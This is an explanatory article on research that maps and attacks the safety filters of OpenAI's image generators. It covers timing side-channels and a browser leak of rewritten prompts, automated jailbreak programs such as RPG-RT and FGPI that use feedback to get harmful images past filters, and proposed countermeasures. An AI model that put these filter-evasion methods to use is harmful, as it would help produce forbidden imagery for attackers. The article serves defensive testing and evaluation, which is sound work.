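The programming interface gave only generic errors, but with ChatGPT, OpenAI's server sent the user's browser information that the page never showed. This included the language model's rewrite of the prompt, sent as the model wrote it, and the internal error when image generation failed. The researchers reported this to OpenAI on 19 October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later. One of the study's six proposed fixes is to send users' browsers only what the page needs.

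The leak let the researchers measure how long the rewriting took and how long the image took after that, instead of only the total response time. This is no longer strictly black-box testing, and they call it grey-box.

The researchers first measured normal timings by running 362 requests with harmless prompts from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs. Rewriting nearly always took less than 4.8 seconds, and generation took longer. They chose this threshold with a standard method that finds the cutoff that best separates two groups in mixed data. Only five rewriting times fell on the wrong side, giving an F1 score of 0.99.

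Then they used harmful prompts to collect 40 errors, which were of three kinds:

- "Content policy" errors, which told ChatGPT that the request broke the rules, came early in relation to the 4.8-second line. The researchers take them for the work of a filter on the text.
- "Rate limit" errors, for users who had made too many requests, all came early as well. This makes sense, because there is little point in checking a user's quota after paying for the picture.
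- Errors that mentioned only an unspecified "issue" with generating the image all came after the line. The researchers suggest that these were pictures that an output filter had blocked.

The rate-limit errors are a useful check on the method because they have a known cause unrelated to the picture's content, and they appeared where they should. The third group is harder to interpret because a technical fault during generation would also produce a late error with a vague message about an issue. If harmless prompts had produced these late errors about as often, the errors would have been ordinary faults, but the researchers don't report such a comparison.

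The starting point of the timing also matters, because the 4.8-second line separates the durations of two steps. An error after 4.8 seconds suggests a finished picture only if timing began when ChatGPT passed on the rewritten prompt. If it began with the user's original request, an error at six seconds could have come before any picture existed. The paper doesn't say which starting point it used for the errors. The first seems more likely, because the leak let the researchers time the image step separately, and their conclusion depends on that starting point.

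Still, the late errors in ChatGPT and the late refusals in the programming interface both suggest an output filter. Because they come from different interfaces and different kinds of measurement, together they make a considerably stronger case than either would alone. If there was such a filter, users whose harmless pictures were blocked by mistake would have had no reason to suspect it, because the internal message instructed ChatGPT to use the word "issues" in its explanation, which made the block sound like a technical problem.

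The 4.8-second figure applied to ChatGPT with the GPT-4o language model in 2024, and the researchers expected average times to change as OpenAI updated the systems. A tester of another product would first have to measure a new baseline with harmless prompts.

### How rewriting softened prompts

OpenAI used prompt rewriting partly as a safeguard, to remove the names of public figures and describe branded objects generically. In an example from its system card, a prompt for LeBron James as a jockey became one for "a professional basketball player as a jockey".

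Villa and colleagues wanted to know whether rewriting also toned down violent or hateful language. They scored each original prompt and its rewritten version with the Moderation API, which at the time gave 11 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a list of numbers, *O* for the original and *R* for the rewritten prompt, and calculated two things. The theme similarity is the cosine similarity of the two lists, and shows whether the two texts raise the same kinds of concern. The absolute change shows whether the concern as a whole grew or shrank:

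absolute change = (|R| − |O|) / |O| × 100%

Suppose a hypothetical prompt, scored on only two categories, gets 0.8 for violence and 0.6 for harassment, so its score vector has length 1. If the rewritten version scores 0.2 and 0.15, the length is 0.25. The theme similarity is still 1 because the proportions are the same, but the absolute change is −75 percent.

In the English part of the test, DALL·E 3 accepted 33 prompts. The median change in score was −83.72 percent and the mean −64.46 percent. Such a gap can arise because a score can fall by at most 100 percent but can rise by more than that. A rise from 0.02 to 0.05, for example, counts as +150 percent although both scores are tiny, and a few such cases will pull the mean up. The median therefore better describes the typical change.

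OpenAI's *Moderation* explains that each score is the classifier's confidence that the text contains a certain kind of content. The score does not measure how severe the content is, so the median does not show that rewriting made prompts 84 percent less harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a blunt request for a picture of a starving, injured child became a gentler description with a call for empathy. Its score fell by almost 98 percent, but the rewritten text still described a malnourished young person with visible fractures.

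The 33 prompts are also a selected group, because the researchers could see the rewritten text only when DALL·E 3 accepted a request. Rewriting may have done much less to make the refused prompts acceptable, which might be why the system refused them.

A developer would most like to know whether softening prompts led to fewer violating pictures. The direct test would be to send the original and the rewritten prompt to the same image model and have a judge compare the pictures. OpenAI could have done this, but outsiders could not, because they could not turn off DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting.

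### How much of the map is measurement

The finished map has four filters.

| Filter on the map | Main evidence | What remained a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the rewriting model (DALL·E 3 only) | No refusal in under 1.07 seconds; different decisions on identical prompts | Whether another, slower check came first |
| Check on the text | DALL·E 2's refusals within 0.25 seconds; DALL·E 3's early "content policy" errors | Whether DALL·E 3 used a list, a classifier or both |
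| Check on the embedding | DALL·E 2's later refusals of altered terms | Whether the check used embeddings at all |
| Check on the picture | DALL·E 3's refusals near 12.5 seconds and its late "issue" errors | What the filter looked for, and whether some errors were technical faults |

Villa and colleagues write that they lacked the access to establish the inner workings in the right-hand column, so they inferred them from their own experiments, earlier research and the few details in OpenAI's documents. The embedding check has the weakest support. The paper reports no separate measurement of it for DALL·E 3, and timing could hardly have distinguished it from a check on the text, because there is no slow step between the two.

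The filters were only partly "previously unknown", as the researchers call them. OpenAI's card had listed the main safeguards of DALL·E 3 in October 2023: refusals by ChatGPT, input classifiers, blocklists, rewriting and output classifiers. All of these except the input classifiers correspond well to something on the map. OpenAI applied the input classifiers to the conversation between ChatGPT and the user, while the map shows no separate filter on a user's own words before DALL·E 3 rewrote them. The embedding check is on the map but not on OpenAI's list. The study added evidence that the safeguards actually operated, and it gave their likely order, which the card did not.

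The card also shows how much easier it is to map the filters from inside. OpenAI tested whether 500 difficult prompts would make the launch version of DALL·E 3 produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8 percent, the image component refused another 29.0 percent, and 0.7 percent led to a picture of a public figure. OpenAI could count the refusals at each stage, while Villa and colleagues had to estimate them from delays and error messages. For one of DALL·E's successors, outsiders no longer need to infer the basic order of the filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes checks before a request reaches the image model and further checks on the finished picture before the user sees it.

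## Limiting what responses reveal

An attacker who knows the order of the filters can use response times, rewritten prompts and error messages to work out which one stopped a particular request. Villa and colleagues therefore propose six countermeasures, which they describe as relatively inexpensive patches. They tested part of one and none of the other five.

### Delays that hide which filter acted

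Adding a random delay to every refusal hides a filter's speed from a tester who sends a request once, but not from one who repeats it.

In an invented example, a word list refuses a prompt after 0.2 seconds, a check on the rewritten text refuses after 3.3 seconds, and the service adds a random delay of 0 to 10 seconds to both. A refusal after 6 seconds could have come from either check, but a refusal in under 3.3 seconds can only have come from the word list. The word list refuses that quickly whenever the added delay is under 3.1 seconds, which happens 31 percent of the time. If the word list is blocking the prompt, ten attempts have about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.69^10) of producing at least one such refusal, which is enough to rule out the slower check. The average refusal times also differ, at 5.2 and 8.3 seconds. A longer random delay only increases the number of attempts the tester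 needs.

Villa and colleagues instead propose matching the timing of refusals to that of successful requests. When a filter refuses a prompt, the service picks a random time from the distribution of successful response times and holds the refusal until that much time has passed.

| Request | Refusal ready after | Time drawn from successes | Refusal arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the word list | 0.2 s | 12.4 s | 12.4 s |
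| The same prompt again | 0.2 s | 11.1 s | 11.1 s |
| Stopped by the check on the rewritten text | 3.3 s | 13.0 s | 13.0 s |
| The same prompt again | 3.3 s | 11.6 s | 11.6 s |

The waiting time for a refusal now depends only on the draw, so its minimum, average and spread are the same for both checks. A tester who repeats the request, however many times, learns only how long successful requests take.

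To see whether this was feasible, the researchers fitted standard probability curves to the successful response times and measured the largest gap between each curve and the data. The p-values were 0.894 for DALL·E 2, 0.190 for the DALL·E 3 programming interface and 0.108 for ChatGPT. A very low value would have indicated a bad fit, so simple curves described the times reasonably well. But the researchers didn't test whether a tester could still tell the filters apart once refusals were delayed. The curves may be unnecessary, because a service could draw from its log of recent response times, which would also reflect changes in server load.

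The rule probably needs an exception for the output filter, which the paper doesn't discuss. Successful pictures go through that filter too, so a refusal there already takes about as long as a success. If the service also drew a response time for that refusal, it would arrive at its natural time or the drawn time, whichever was later. Suppose successful requests take 10, 12 or 14 seconds with equal probability, an average of 12. Output refusals would then average 12.9 seconds. A tester who timed enough requests could find that difference, so the service should send these refusals without extra delay.

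The drawback is that honest users whose harmless requests contain a word on the list would wait 12 seconds instead of a fraction of a second, and would wait again each time they reworded the request.

### Withholding rewritten prompts and internal messages

An attacker can learn from rewritten prompts what the rewriting model removes and what it leaves in. Villa and colleagues therefore recommend that services stop returning them. This is harder in a chatbot, where the rewritten prompt remains part of the conversation and a user might persuade the chatbot to repeat it. The researchers suggest deleting the text from the conversation as soon as the image model has used it, so that the chatbot can't reveal it.

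This makes editing harder. If the user asks for the otter's scarf to be green, the chatbot needs to see the old description so that it can change only the scarf. The proposed solution is to restore the old description while the chatbot writes the new one and to leave it out when the chatbot talks to the user.

Withholding the rewritten prompt would also deprive developers of a debugging aid that OpenAI and Microsoft still offer with some models. However, a participant in the forum thread *Worried about being banned* points out that DALL·E 3 returned the rewritten prompt only with a finished picture. Developers therefore didn't get it when a request was refused, which is when it would have been most useful. Another participant reports that DALL·E 3 refused "cross-stitch giraffe" every time, and they could not check whether the rewriting had caused the refusals.

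Another countermeasure is to close the leak that exposed ChatGPT's rewritten prompts and internal errors to the user's browser. Sending only what the page needs takes some programming work but has no downside for ordinary users, so this is probably the easiest of the six countermeasures to justify. It doesn't solve the timing problem, because attackers could still estimate how long each step takes, though less precisely, using another method the researchers describe.

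### Languages, repeated attempts and older models

In the DALL·E 3 tests, prompts in one less common language produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as English prompts, according to an image classifier. Villa and colleagues suggest translating such prompts into English, or another well-covered language, as a separate first step before the safety checks. DALL·E 3's rewriting model already had instructions to write its prompts in English, but it translated and softened the request in a single step.

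Translation takes time, and translations are likely to be worst in the languages that need them most, because those languages have little text online. A bad translation can make a harmless request look forbidden or hide a harmful one. If the developer uses an outside translation service, that company also receives users' prompts. The researchers see better training data as the long-term solution.

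They next propose storing each refused prompt for a limited time and refusing exact repeats immediately, before any other filter runs. A tester who repeats a prompt to average out the noise would be timing only this cache. The cache would also prevent people from repeating a prompt until it gets through. If a system refuses a forbidden prompt 80 percent of the time, someone who tries five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one picture. With a cache, every repeat after the first refusal is also refused, so the chance stays at 20 percent.

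The cache also applies to harmless prompts, so if one is refused by chance, that wording stays blocked until the entry expires. A cache shared by all users would also create a new leak, because an unusually fast refusal would reveal that someone had recently tried the same prompt. Delaying cached refusals to match the timing of uncached ones would hide this. The cache does not affect reworded prompts.

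The last proposal is for companies that offer several models at once, since a tester can send the same prompts to each and look for the one with the weakest filters. Villa and colleagues want developers to build filters as separate modules that work with every model. DALL·E 2, for example, would have used DALL·E 3's encoder for a safety check before using its own to make the picture. The problem has outlasted both models. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models* lists four GPT Image models side by side.

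Sharing a new filter also spreads its false blocks. In *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop Culture References)*, a developer complains that the newer model refused a Yoda meme that DALL·E 3 had accepted. If DALL·E 3 had used the newer model's filter, it would have refused the meme as well. A weakness in a shared filter would affect every product that uses it.

The paper also urges companies to adopt public filters that outside researchers have examined. This partly conflicts with its efforts to prevent comparisons, because anyone could then repeat the membership test that the researchers ran with the Moderation API. The tradeoff may be worthwhile if outside scrutiny makes the filter much better.

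### Detecting a suspicious run of requests

An attacker looking for a gap usually has to send many requests, and their pattern can reveal the attack. As future research, Villa and colleagues suggest looking for consecutive requests that are unusually similar, combined with results that keep switching between refusal and success. Here is an invented example with 40 requests from each user, using cosine similarity between consecutive prompts.

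| User | Average similarity | Refusals | Switches between refusal and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer adjusting a poster | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| Teacher making varied worksheets | 0.35 | 3 | 6 |
| Automated search for a gap | 0.95 | 19 | 27 |

The frequent switching between results distinguishes the search from the designer, which similarity alone would not do. The switching happens because the search stays near the decision boundary, where a small change in wording can reverse the result.

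Researchers have built similar detectors for image classifiers. *AdvQDet* (2024) compares the embedding of each new picture with those of all earlier ones, and reports strong results even against attacks adapted to the detector. These results may not carry over to image generators, because attacks on classifiers send pictures that look nearly alike, while two prompts can ask for the same thing in quite different words.

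Honest users can also produce suspicious patterns. In *Worried about being banned*, a developer who was making about 50 pictures every five minutes had requests for pictures of a floating cat refused and worried about suspension. In *API Issue*, several people describe rewording requests they considered harmless until one was accepted. A detector could easily mistake this for an attack, so it would be safer for an alert to trigger a closer look than an automatic ban.

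Companies already monitor behaviour across requests, although the measures they document differ somewhat from what Villa and colleagues propose. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 language model by risk and warns organisations whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. Developers can attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation. The image interface also accepts these identifiers, but they are optional, and the enforcement OpenAI currently describes concerns biology and chemistry.

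Monitoring of this kind reduces users' privacy. Microsoft looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse, and may then have a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs reviewed, first by AI models and then by employees if necessary. Customers can apply to be exempt from human review and the storage it requires, though automated review may continue. A detector that compares new requests with old ones has to keep some record of the old ones, including those of people who did nothing wrong. Villa and colleagues cite research in which such detectors leaked information from one user to another.

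An attacker with enough money can switch between accounts or internet addresses, so each one has a short and unremarkable history. Comparing requests across all accounts would help, but the service would have to store everyone's requests. Alternatively, the service could make accounts harder to get. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to require registration, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Honest users would also lose some anonymity.

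### What a refusal message should contain

Companies disagree about how much to explain. The table summarises current documentation from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The Imagen entry comes from Google Cloud's page on safety settings.

| Interface | Where the block happened | Type of content | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT Image | May name the input or output stage | May give broad categories | No internal labels or scores |
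| Google's Gemini image generation | Separate signals for prompt and picture | Numerical codes, depending on settings | The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text |
| Google's Imagen | Filter codes, depending on version and settings | Same codes | Can return rounded safety scores |
| Microsoft's Azure service | Only from the wording of the message | Not in the published examples | Same error code for prompts and pictures |

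Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* lists a "terminology blocklist" among the possible reasons for blocking a prompt. A tester who received that reason would know that a blocklist had stopped the prompt, which Villa and colleagues had to infer from DALL·E 2's response times. The listed reasons cover Gemini's responses in general, so image requests may never return this one.

If an error message names the stage that blocked a request, a tester doesn't need response times to find it. Matched delays could then hide only timing differences between checks at the same stage. A developer considering matched delays therefore has to decide first whether the stage is worth hiding.

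Scores are probably more dangerous to reveal than stages or broad categories, because they show which of two refused requests came closer to being accepted. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, offer a way to quantify this for language models. They measure how much an average response reveals about what the attacker wants to know, in bits, and derive a minimum number of queries:

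queries ≥ log₂(1 / accepted error rate) / bits leaked per query

If the attacker accepts an error rate of 1 percent, the numerator is about 6.6 bits. Using invented leak rates, the attacker needs at least 67 queries if a plain refusal leaks 0.1 bits, and at least 17 if a more detailed one leaks 0.4 bits. Real attacks may need many more queries than the minimum, so the formula doesn't predict how much a particular message would help the attacker. It shows that reducing the leak raises the minimum number of queries, but the attack becomes impossible only if the leak falls to zero.

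Honest developers need some of the same details. In *API Issue*, the error message listed the stage as output and the category as sexual, so the developer could tell that the filter had blocked the picture rather than the prompt. They still didn't know what was wrong with the picture. The message included a request number and a support address, but the developer didn't use them because they expected OpenAI to do nothing. A company that explains little in its error messages needs an appeals process that people trust.

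OpenAI recommends that apps show users a generic message, perhaps with a light hint about what to change, and keep the details for developers' logs and support staff. This is a sensible compromise for apps with many users, but it is less useful against a determined attacker, who can register as a developer and read the details directly.

### Hiding information when the filter is weak

Hiding information such as scores and response times adds more protection to a strong filter than to a weak one. If a filter misses one forbidden request in four, someone guessing blindly will get one past it in four attempts on average, so hiding this information will hardly slow them down. If it misses one in 10,000, blind guessing takes 10,000 attempts on average, and any hint about which changes help is much more valuable.

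A service also can't hide when a prompt has succeeded, because the user has to receive the picture. If the filters ignore violence altogether, as Stable Diffusion's did, one violent picture is enough to show that something is wrong. Hiding timing or text would not prevent this. Of the six proposals, only better language coverage and shared filters could make the filtering itself substantially stronger, and sharing a filter helps only if the filter is good.

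Secrecy can keep a weak filter in use longer. If refusals don't show which stage blocked a request, outside testers can't easily measure the input filter separately, and they may not notice that it rarely catches anything. A developer can reduce this risk by giving vetted testers the logs and scores it withholds from the public.

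## How feedback guides automated testing

Most outside testers get neither logs nor scores, so they must use each response to decide what to try next. Doing this by hand is slow, and since 2023 researchers have built programs to automate it. Their designs differ considerably, but all of them repeatedly propose a request, send it to the text-to-image system, score the response, and use the score to choose the next request. The feedback is usually the image or the refusal, but response time can also be used, as it was with DALL·E's filters.

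The program improves only at what the score measures, so if the score is badly chosen, the program will get steadily better at something other than finding harmful outputs.

### Finding a boundary with and without a score

A hypothetical service forbids pictures of umbrellas. Yang and colleagues used a similar stand-in, a filter against dogs and cats, to demonstrate their method without unpleasant pictures. A tester prepares 64 descriptions that change in small steps from a plain walking stick, through a folded umbrella, to an open one. Under the service's policy, every description from the 30th onwards counts as an umbrella. The tester wants to find the first description that the filter blocks, and assumes that the filter also blocks all the later ones.

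If the service only allows or blocks each picture, the best plan is to try the middle of the remaining range each time.

| Request | Step tried | Response | First blocked step lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | allowed | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | blocked | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | allowed | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | blocked | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | allowed | 43–44 |
| 6 | 43 | blocked | 43 |

This takes six requests, because each answer halves the range and 2⁶ is 64. The filter starts 13 steps too late, so it lets through the violations at steps 30 to 42.

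If the service also returns how far each picture scores above or below the filter's threshold, the tester can estimate the boundary from two requests. For example, if step 32 scores −0.21 and step 48 scores +0.11, the score has risen by 0.32 over 16 steps, or 0.02 per step. If it rises in a straight line, it crosses zero at about step 42.5. Real scores rarely do, so a careful tester would use another request or two to check.

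The saving is only a few requests in this example, but real requests can vary in many ways at once. A description with 20 details that can each be present or absent has 2²⁰ versions, about a million. If the details' effects on the score add up, a tester can measure all of them with 21 requests, one for the starting version and one for each detail changed. With yes-or-no answers, all 21 might be refused, and the tester would then know that no single change is enough, but not which change came closest.

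Feedback is less useful when successes are rare. If one request in 2,000 produces an umbrella, a tester who sends 500 has a 78 percent chance (0.9995⁵⁰⁰) of getting none. The tester would then have 500 identical refusals and no reason to prefer one request to another. This problem is called sparse feedback. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that violations are rare on modern production systems and that some widely used testing methods cannot get started there because they have no successes to learn from.

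### Refused, harmless or violating

Suppose a service forbids pictures of umbrellas, and a testing program asks it for a woman with an umbrella on a rainy street. The service may refuse, return a woman in a raincoat, or return a woman with an umbrella. If the program counts every returned picture as a success, it will score the raincoat and the umbrella equally. Raincoats are much easier to get, so the search will drift towards harmless requests, and the program will report that it got past the filter nearly every time.

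*GenBreak* (2025) criticises some earlier methods for getting past safeguards without producing anything really harmful, and others for producing very harmful pictures from prompts that filters easily catch.

Treating refusals and harmless pictures as one kind of failure also loses information. In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DALL·E 3 with 140 runs of their program, FGPI, and counted refusals separately. The middle row below is the remainder.

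| Outcome | Before feedback | After up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 17 | 9 |
| Allowed but harmless | 44 | 11 |
| Violating | 79 | 120 |

Refusals fell by 8 and harmless pictures by 33. So most of the 41 additional violations seem to have come from requests that the system was already accepting, and the program mainly got better at producing the content it was aiming for. A developer who saw only the refusals would probably have concluded that not much had changed. (The violation counts depend on a panel of automatic detectors, and an alarm from any one of them was enough.)

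### How RPG-RT turns an outcome into a number

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes RPG-RT, a program built around these three outcomes. A language model writes several versions of each test prompt and sends them to the target system. A detector then checks any pictures that come back.

To score a picture, the program compares it with what the original prompt was meant to produce. It runs that prompt on an image model without safeguards and measures how closely the target's picture resembles the results. A refusal contains no picture, so its similarity is zero, the lowest possible. Without the similarity measure, the program could find one violating picture and keep producing it whatever the prompt, which would leave most of the system untested.

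CLIP's similarity score covers the whole picture, so it can't show whether two pictures match because of the forbidden content or because of the background. The researchers therefore trained a small model to split the CLIP embedding into a part for the harmful content and a part for everything else. The program combines the two:

score = harmfulness + weight × similarity of everything else

Here is how that would work for the woman on the rainy street, with "umbrella" in place of harmfulness, a weight of 1.5 and invented scores.

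| Response | Umbrella | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0 | – |
| Woman in a raincoat, same street | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Umbrella on a beach | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.35 |
| Woman with an umbrella, same street | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.25 |

RPG-RT ranks results by type first, so a violating picture always ranks above a harmless one or a refusal. It uses the score only to rank pictures of the same type, because the score alone would wrongly place the raincoat above the umbrella on the beach.

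The program doesn't rank refusals against harmless pictures. Cao and colleagues see some value in both, since a harmless picture means the request got through, while a refusal suggests that the request was close to the forbidden content. That makes sense, because a program that ranked harmless pictures higher would drift back towards harmless subjects such as raincoats.

The program uses the rankings to pair prompts that did better with prompts that did worse. It retrains the language model on these pairs before the next round, making the model more likely to write prompts like the better ones. If the text-to-image system refuses every prompt, there are no pairs and the training stops. If it returns only harmless pictures, there are no violating examples to train the scoring model on. Cao and colleagues discuss both cases but met neither, even on commercial services.

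### What the RPG-RT figures measure

On DALL·E 3, the detector flagged 31 percent of RPG-RT's pictures as violations, compared with less than 5 percent for each of the three older methods in the comparison. The test used only ten prompts with 30 pictures each, so a couple of unusually easy prompts could have raised the rate a lot. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that earlier methods' reported rates of up to about 30 percent fell to near zero under a stricter judge.

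The measured risk also depends on whether violations are counted per picture or per prompt. Against Stable Diffusion's old output filter, 14 percent of the pictures from Yang and colleagues' method, SneakyPrompt, were violations, but 84 percent of the prompts produced at least one violation in 30 attempts. The first figure is closer to the risk from a single request, and the second to the risk from someone who keeps trying.

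RPG-RT's success rate against that filter ranged from 23 to 78 percent, depending only on the weight given to similarity. The rate was highest when the program could depart furthest from the original prompt, so a success rate is hard to interpret without some measure of how far the images departed from it.

The detector can also misdirect the whole search. To detect discrimination, Cao and colleagues used a skin-colour classifier and counted pictures of people with darker skin as unsafe. A program that follows this signal will learn to produce pictures of dark-skinned people, which is not discrimination. The results for that category are probably best disregarded.

 

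### From SneakyPrompt to feedback in words

According to Yang and colleagues, *SneakyPrompt* (2023) was the first automated framework for testing safety filters. It scored returned pictures by similarity and gave refusals a small penalty, which let the researchers run the same procedure against several filters and compare how many requests each one took. *FLIRT* (2023) used a language model to write new prompts, with earlier prompts as examples. Its feedback was fairly crude because it came from a classifier that did not describe the picture.

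FGPI (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to explain in words how a result missed the target. For the umbrella service, the explanation "she is wearing a raincoat and her hands are empty" shows the program what is missing, which the label "harmless" would not. The explanations also help people fix the system, and Xu and colleagues used them to sort 500 successful prompts by type of weakness. But most of their tests were on open models without added filters, so the results apply more to the image models than to complete products.

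*GenBreak*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, trains a language model with separate rewards for getting past filters and for the harmfulness of the picture. The training uses a stand-in image model, where the program can score a picture even if a filter would have blocked it. This partly addresses the problem of sparse feedback, because the program can still learn how close a blocked attempt came to succeeding. Outsiders depend on the stand-in resembling the real product, but a developer can collect the same scores from the product itself. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), the judge gives separate feedback on the prompt and the picture, and the program learns from its history of attempts without retraining.

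### What developers can do with an automated tester

Automation makes it easier to test a wider range of prompts. *From Seed to Harvest*, for example, used language models to turn each human-written test prompt into 28 new ones. The extra coverage depends on how much the new prompts differ, since 28 rewordings of one idea still test only that idea.

A developer can also run the same tester against different safeguards. RPG-RT's success rate was 43 percent against Stable Diffusion's old filter alone. It fell to 14 percent when Cao and colleagues combined the filter with a text classifier and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image model away from unsafe content. Layering safeguards seems to have helped considerably, although the comparison doesn't show how many more harmless requests the combination blocked.

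Developers can turn prompts that once produced violations into a regression test, a fixed set that they rerun after every update to see whether old faults have returned. Xu and colleagues similarly took prompts that had succeeded on one open model and ran them on three others, where 70 to 88 percent succeeded again. The regression test should also include harmless requests, such as raincoats and walking sticks for the umbrella service, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

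Image models' outputs vary randomly, so small changes in the result may be due to chance. If 10 of 200 stored prompts produce violations before an update and 16 do afterwards, the difference is 6, with a standard error of about 5. The developer should repeat the test before attributing the increase to the update.

A fixed set of prompts also becomes less informative over time. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that developers often patch the human-written prompts that used to work, so a good result may only show that the developer fixed those prompts. A fresh search can find new faults, but the automated tester may need retraining first. When Cao and colleagues trained RPG-RT against Safe Latent Diffusion, it succeeded 77 percent of the time against that system but only 4 percent of the time against Stable Diffusion's old filter. When they trained it directly against the filter, it succeeded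 43 percent of the time. A developer who replaced Safe Latent Diffusion with the filter and didn't retrain RPG-RT would therefore have badly overestimated the improvement.

One training run of RPG-RT took 9,000 requests and about a day of computing. A service that watches for suspicious patterns of requests might well notice an outsider retraining this way, while a developer testing its own system only has to pay for the computing.

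### Publishing a tool that attackers could use

An obvious objection to this research is that attackers can use the same feedback loop, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could adopt their method, RPG-RT. Once trained, RPG-RT can rewrite a new prompt in about two seconds without sending further requests to the target, so a leaked copy of the trained model would save an attacker most of the work. The attacker would also send far fewer requests, leaving the service's monitoring much less to detect.

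Researchers often limit what they release for this reason. Villa and colleagues replaced their harmful prompts with hashes. Cao and colleagues wrote that they would disclose their findings to the companies and require people to request access to RPG-RT's code and unsafe results. But the later conference abstract of their paper, *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, links to the code on a public site, and Xu and colleagues released both their code and their training data.

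Publishing a method in detail lets other researchers check a reported success rate and helps small developers who may not be able to build their own tester. Most of this doesn't require releasing working prompts or a trained attack model. A paper can describe the scoring rules, the judge, the number of attempts and the results for each category, while the researchers share the prompts privately with the affected company and vetted testers. The company can then add the prompts to its regression tests before the public sees them.

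## Why reported success rates fell when the judge was checked

Different judges can give very different success rates for the same pictures. For its prompts about bias, *From Seed to Harvest* reports a success rate of 41 percent with Stable Diffusion's old filter as the judge, 31 percent with the nudity detector NudeNet and 6 percent with Q16. The first two judges detect sexual content, so their figures hardly measure bias.

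In 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several popular judges with human labels and then rescored the output of earlier testing programs. In one run, the success rate fell from 73.3 percent of prompts to 6.7 percent. On DALL·E 3, one program's success rate fell from a published 31 percent to near zero. Inaccurate judges explain much of these drops, but probably not all of them.

The researchers work for White Circle, a Paris company that sells software for checking what goes into and comes out of AI models, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises 11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). Tech.eu's *White Circle lands $11M to help companies secure AI systems* (2026) adds that it helps customers test their systems. White Circle therefore benefits if safeguards look breakable and other people's tests look unreliable. The researchers also evaluated their own program, RISE,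 alongside rival ones. RISE searches for general approaches to writing test requests and reuses the most successful ones. In their favour, the judge they recommend is made by Google, not White Circle, and they promise to release their code and the judging criteria for three of their five categories.

### How far people agreed about the pictures

Members of the research team labelled about 1,300 pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only the explicit ones counted as violations, so a judge that flags borderline pictures will look worse than it would under a policy that forbids such pictures.

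To measure how well the annotators agreed, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. For nudity it was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the image service. For the other categories it ranged from 0.24 for hateful content to 0.38 for self-injury.

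Suppose annotators give the three labels to 50, 20 and 30 percent of pictures. Two people labelling at random in these proportions would agree 38 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3²). A kappa of 0.5 would then mean that two annotators agree on 69 percent of pictures, and a kappa of 0.24, the value for hateful content, would mean that they agree on 53 percent.

When people disagree this much, some of a judge's apparent errors reflect disagreement among the people, as the researchers acknowledge. The annotators had minimal guidance and no examples, while the automatic judge had detailed written criteria, so better instructions might have raised the agreement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses chatbot answers that three people labelled as failed, partially successful or successful attacks, with an agreement of 0.823. The two agreement figures aren't directly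 comparable, because this one is a different statistic that treats a partial disagreement as less serious than a complete one.

For hate and suicide on the newer image models, one annotator did all the labelling, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. Studies often save effort this way. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests text models, nine people labelled the first 40 responses and one person labelled the other 819.

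### Two judges with the same precision

The nudity set for DALL·E 3 contained 189 pictures, of which 53 were explicit violations. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures flagged | True violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the researchers' criteria | 67% | 70% | 55 | 37 |
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 6 | 4 |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% | 120 | 42 |
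| Q16 | 27% | 57% | 111 | 30 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% | 11% | 24 | 6 |

Gemini and InternVL2 are vision-language models, and the others are smaller classifiers.

Gemini and NudeNet have the same precision, so if each flagged 100 pictures from its own larger batch, about 67 would be violations and 33 would be false alarms. Gemini catches 70 percent of violations, so its batch would contain about 96, of which it would miss 29. NudeNet catches only 8 percent, so its batch would contain about 840, of which it would miss about 770. A tester who looked only at the flagged pictures would see no difference between the two judges.

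NudeNet's precision is uncertain because it is calculated from only six pictures, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 50 percent. Its low recall is better supported because it is based on 53 violations, of which NudeNet missed 49.

High recall can also be useless. One detector from ART, an earlier testing project, had 100 percent recall and 28 percent precision. Violations made up 28 percent of the whole set, so the detector must have flagged all or nearly all of the pictures.

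NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, where it found 55 percent of the violations. It probably did worse on DALL·E 3 because that service's own output filter had already removed the obvious violations, and those that got past the filter would tend to get past a similar check too.

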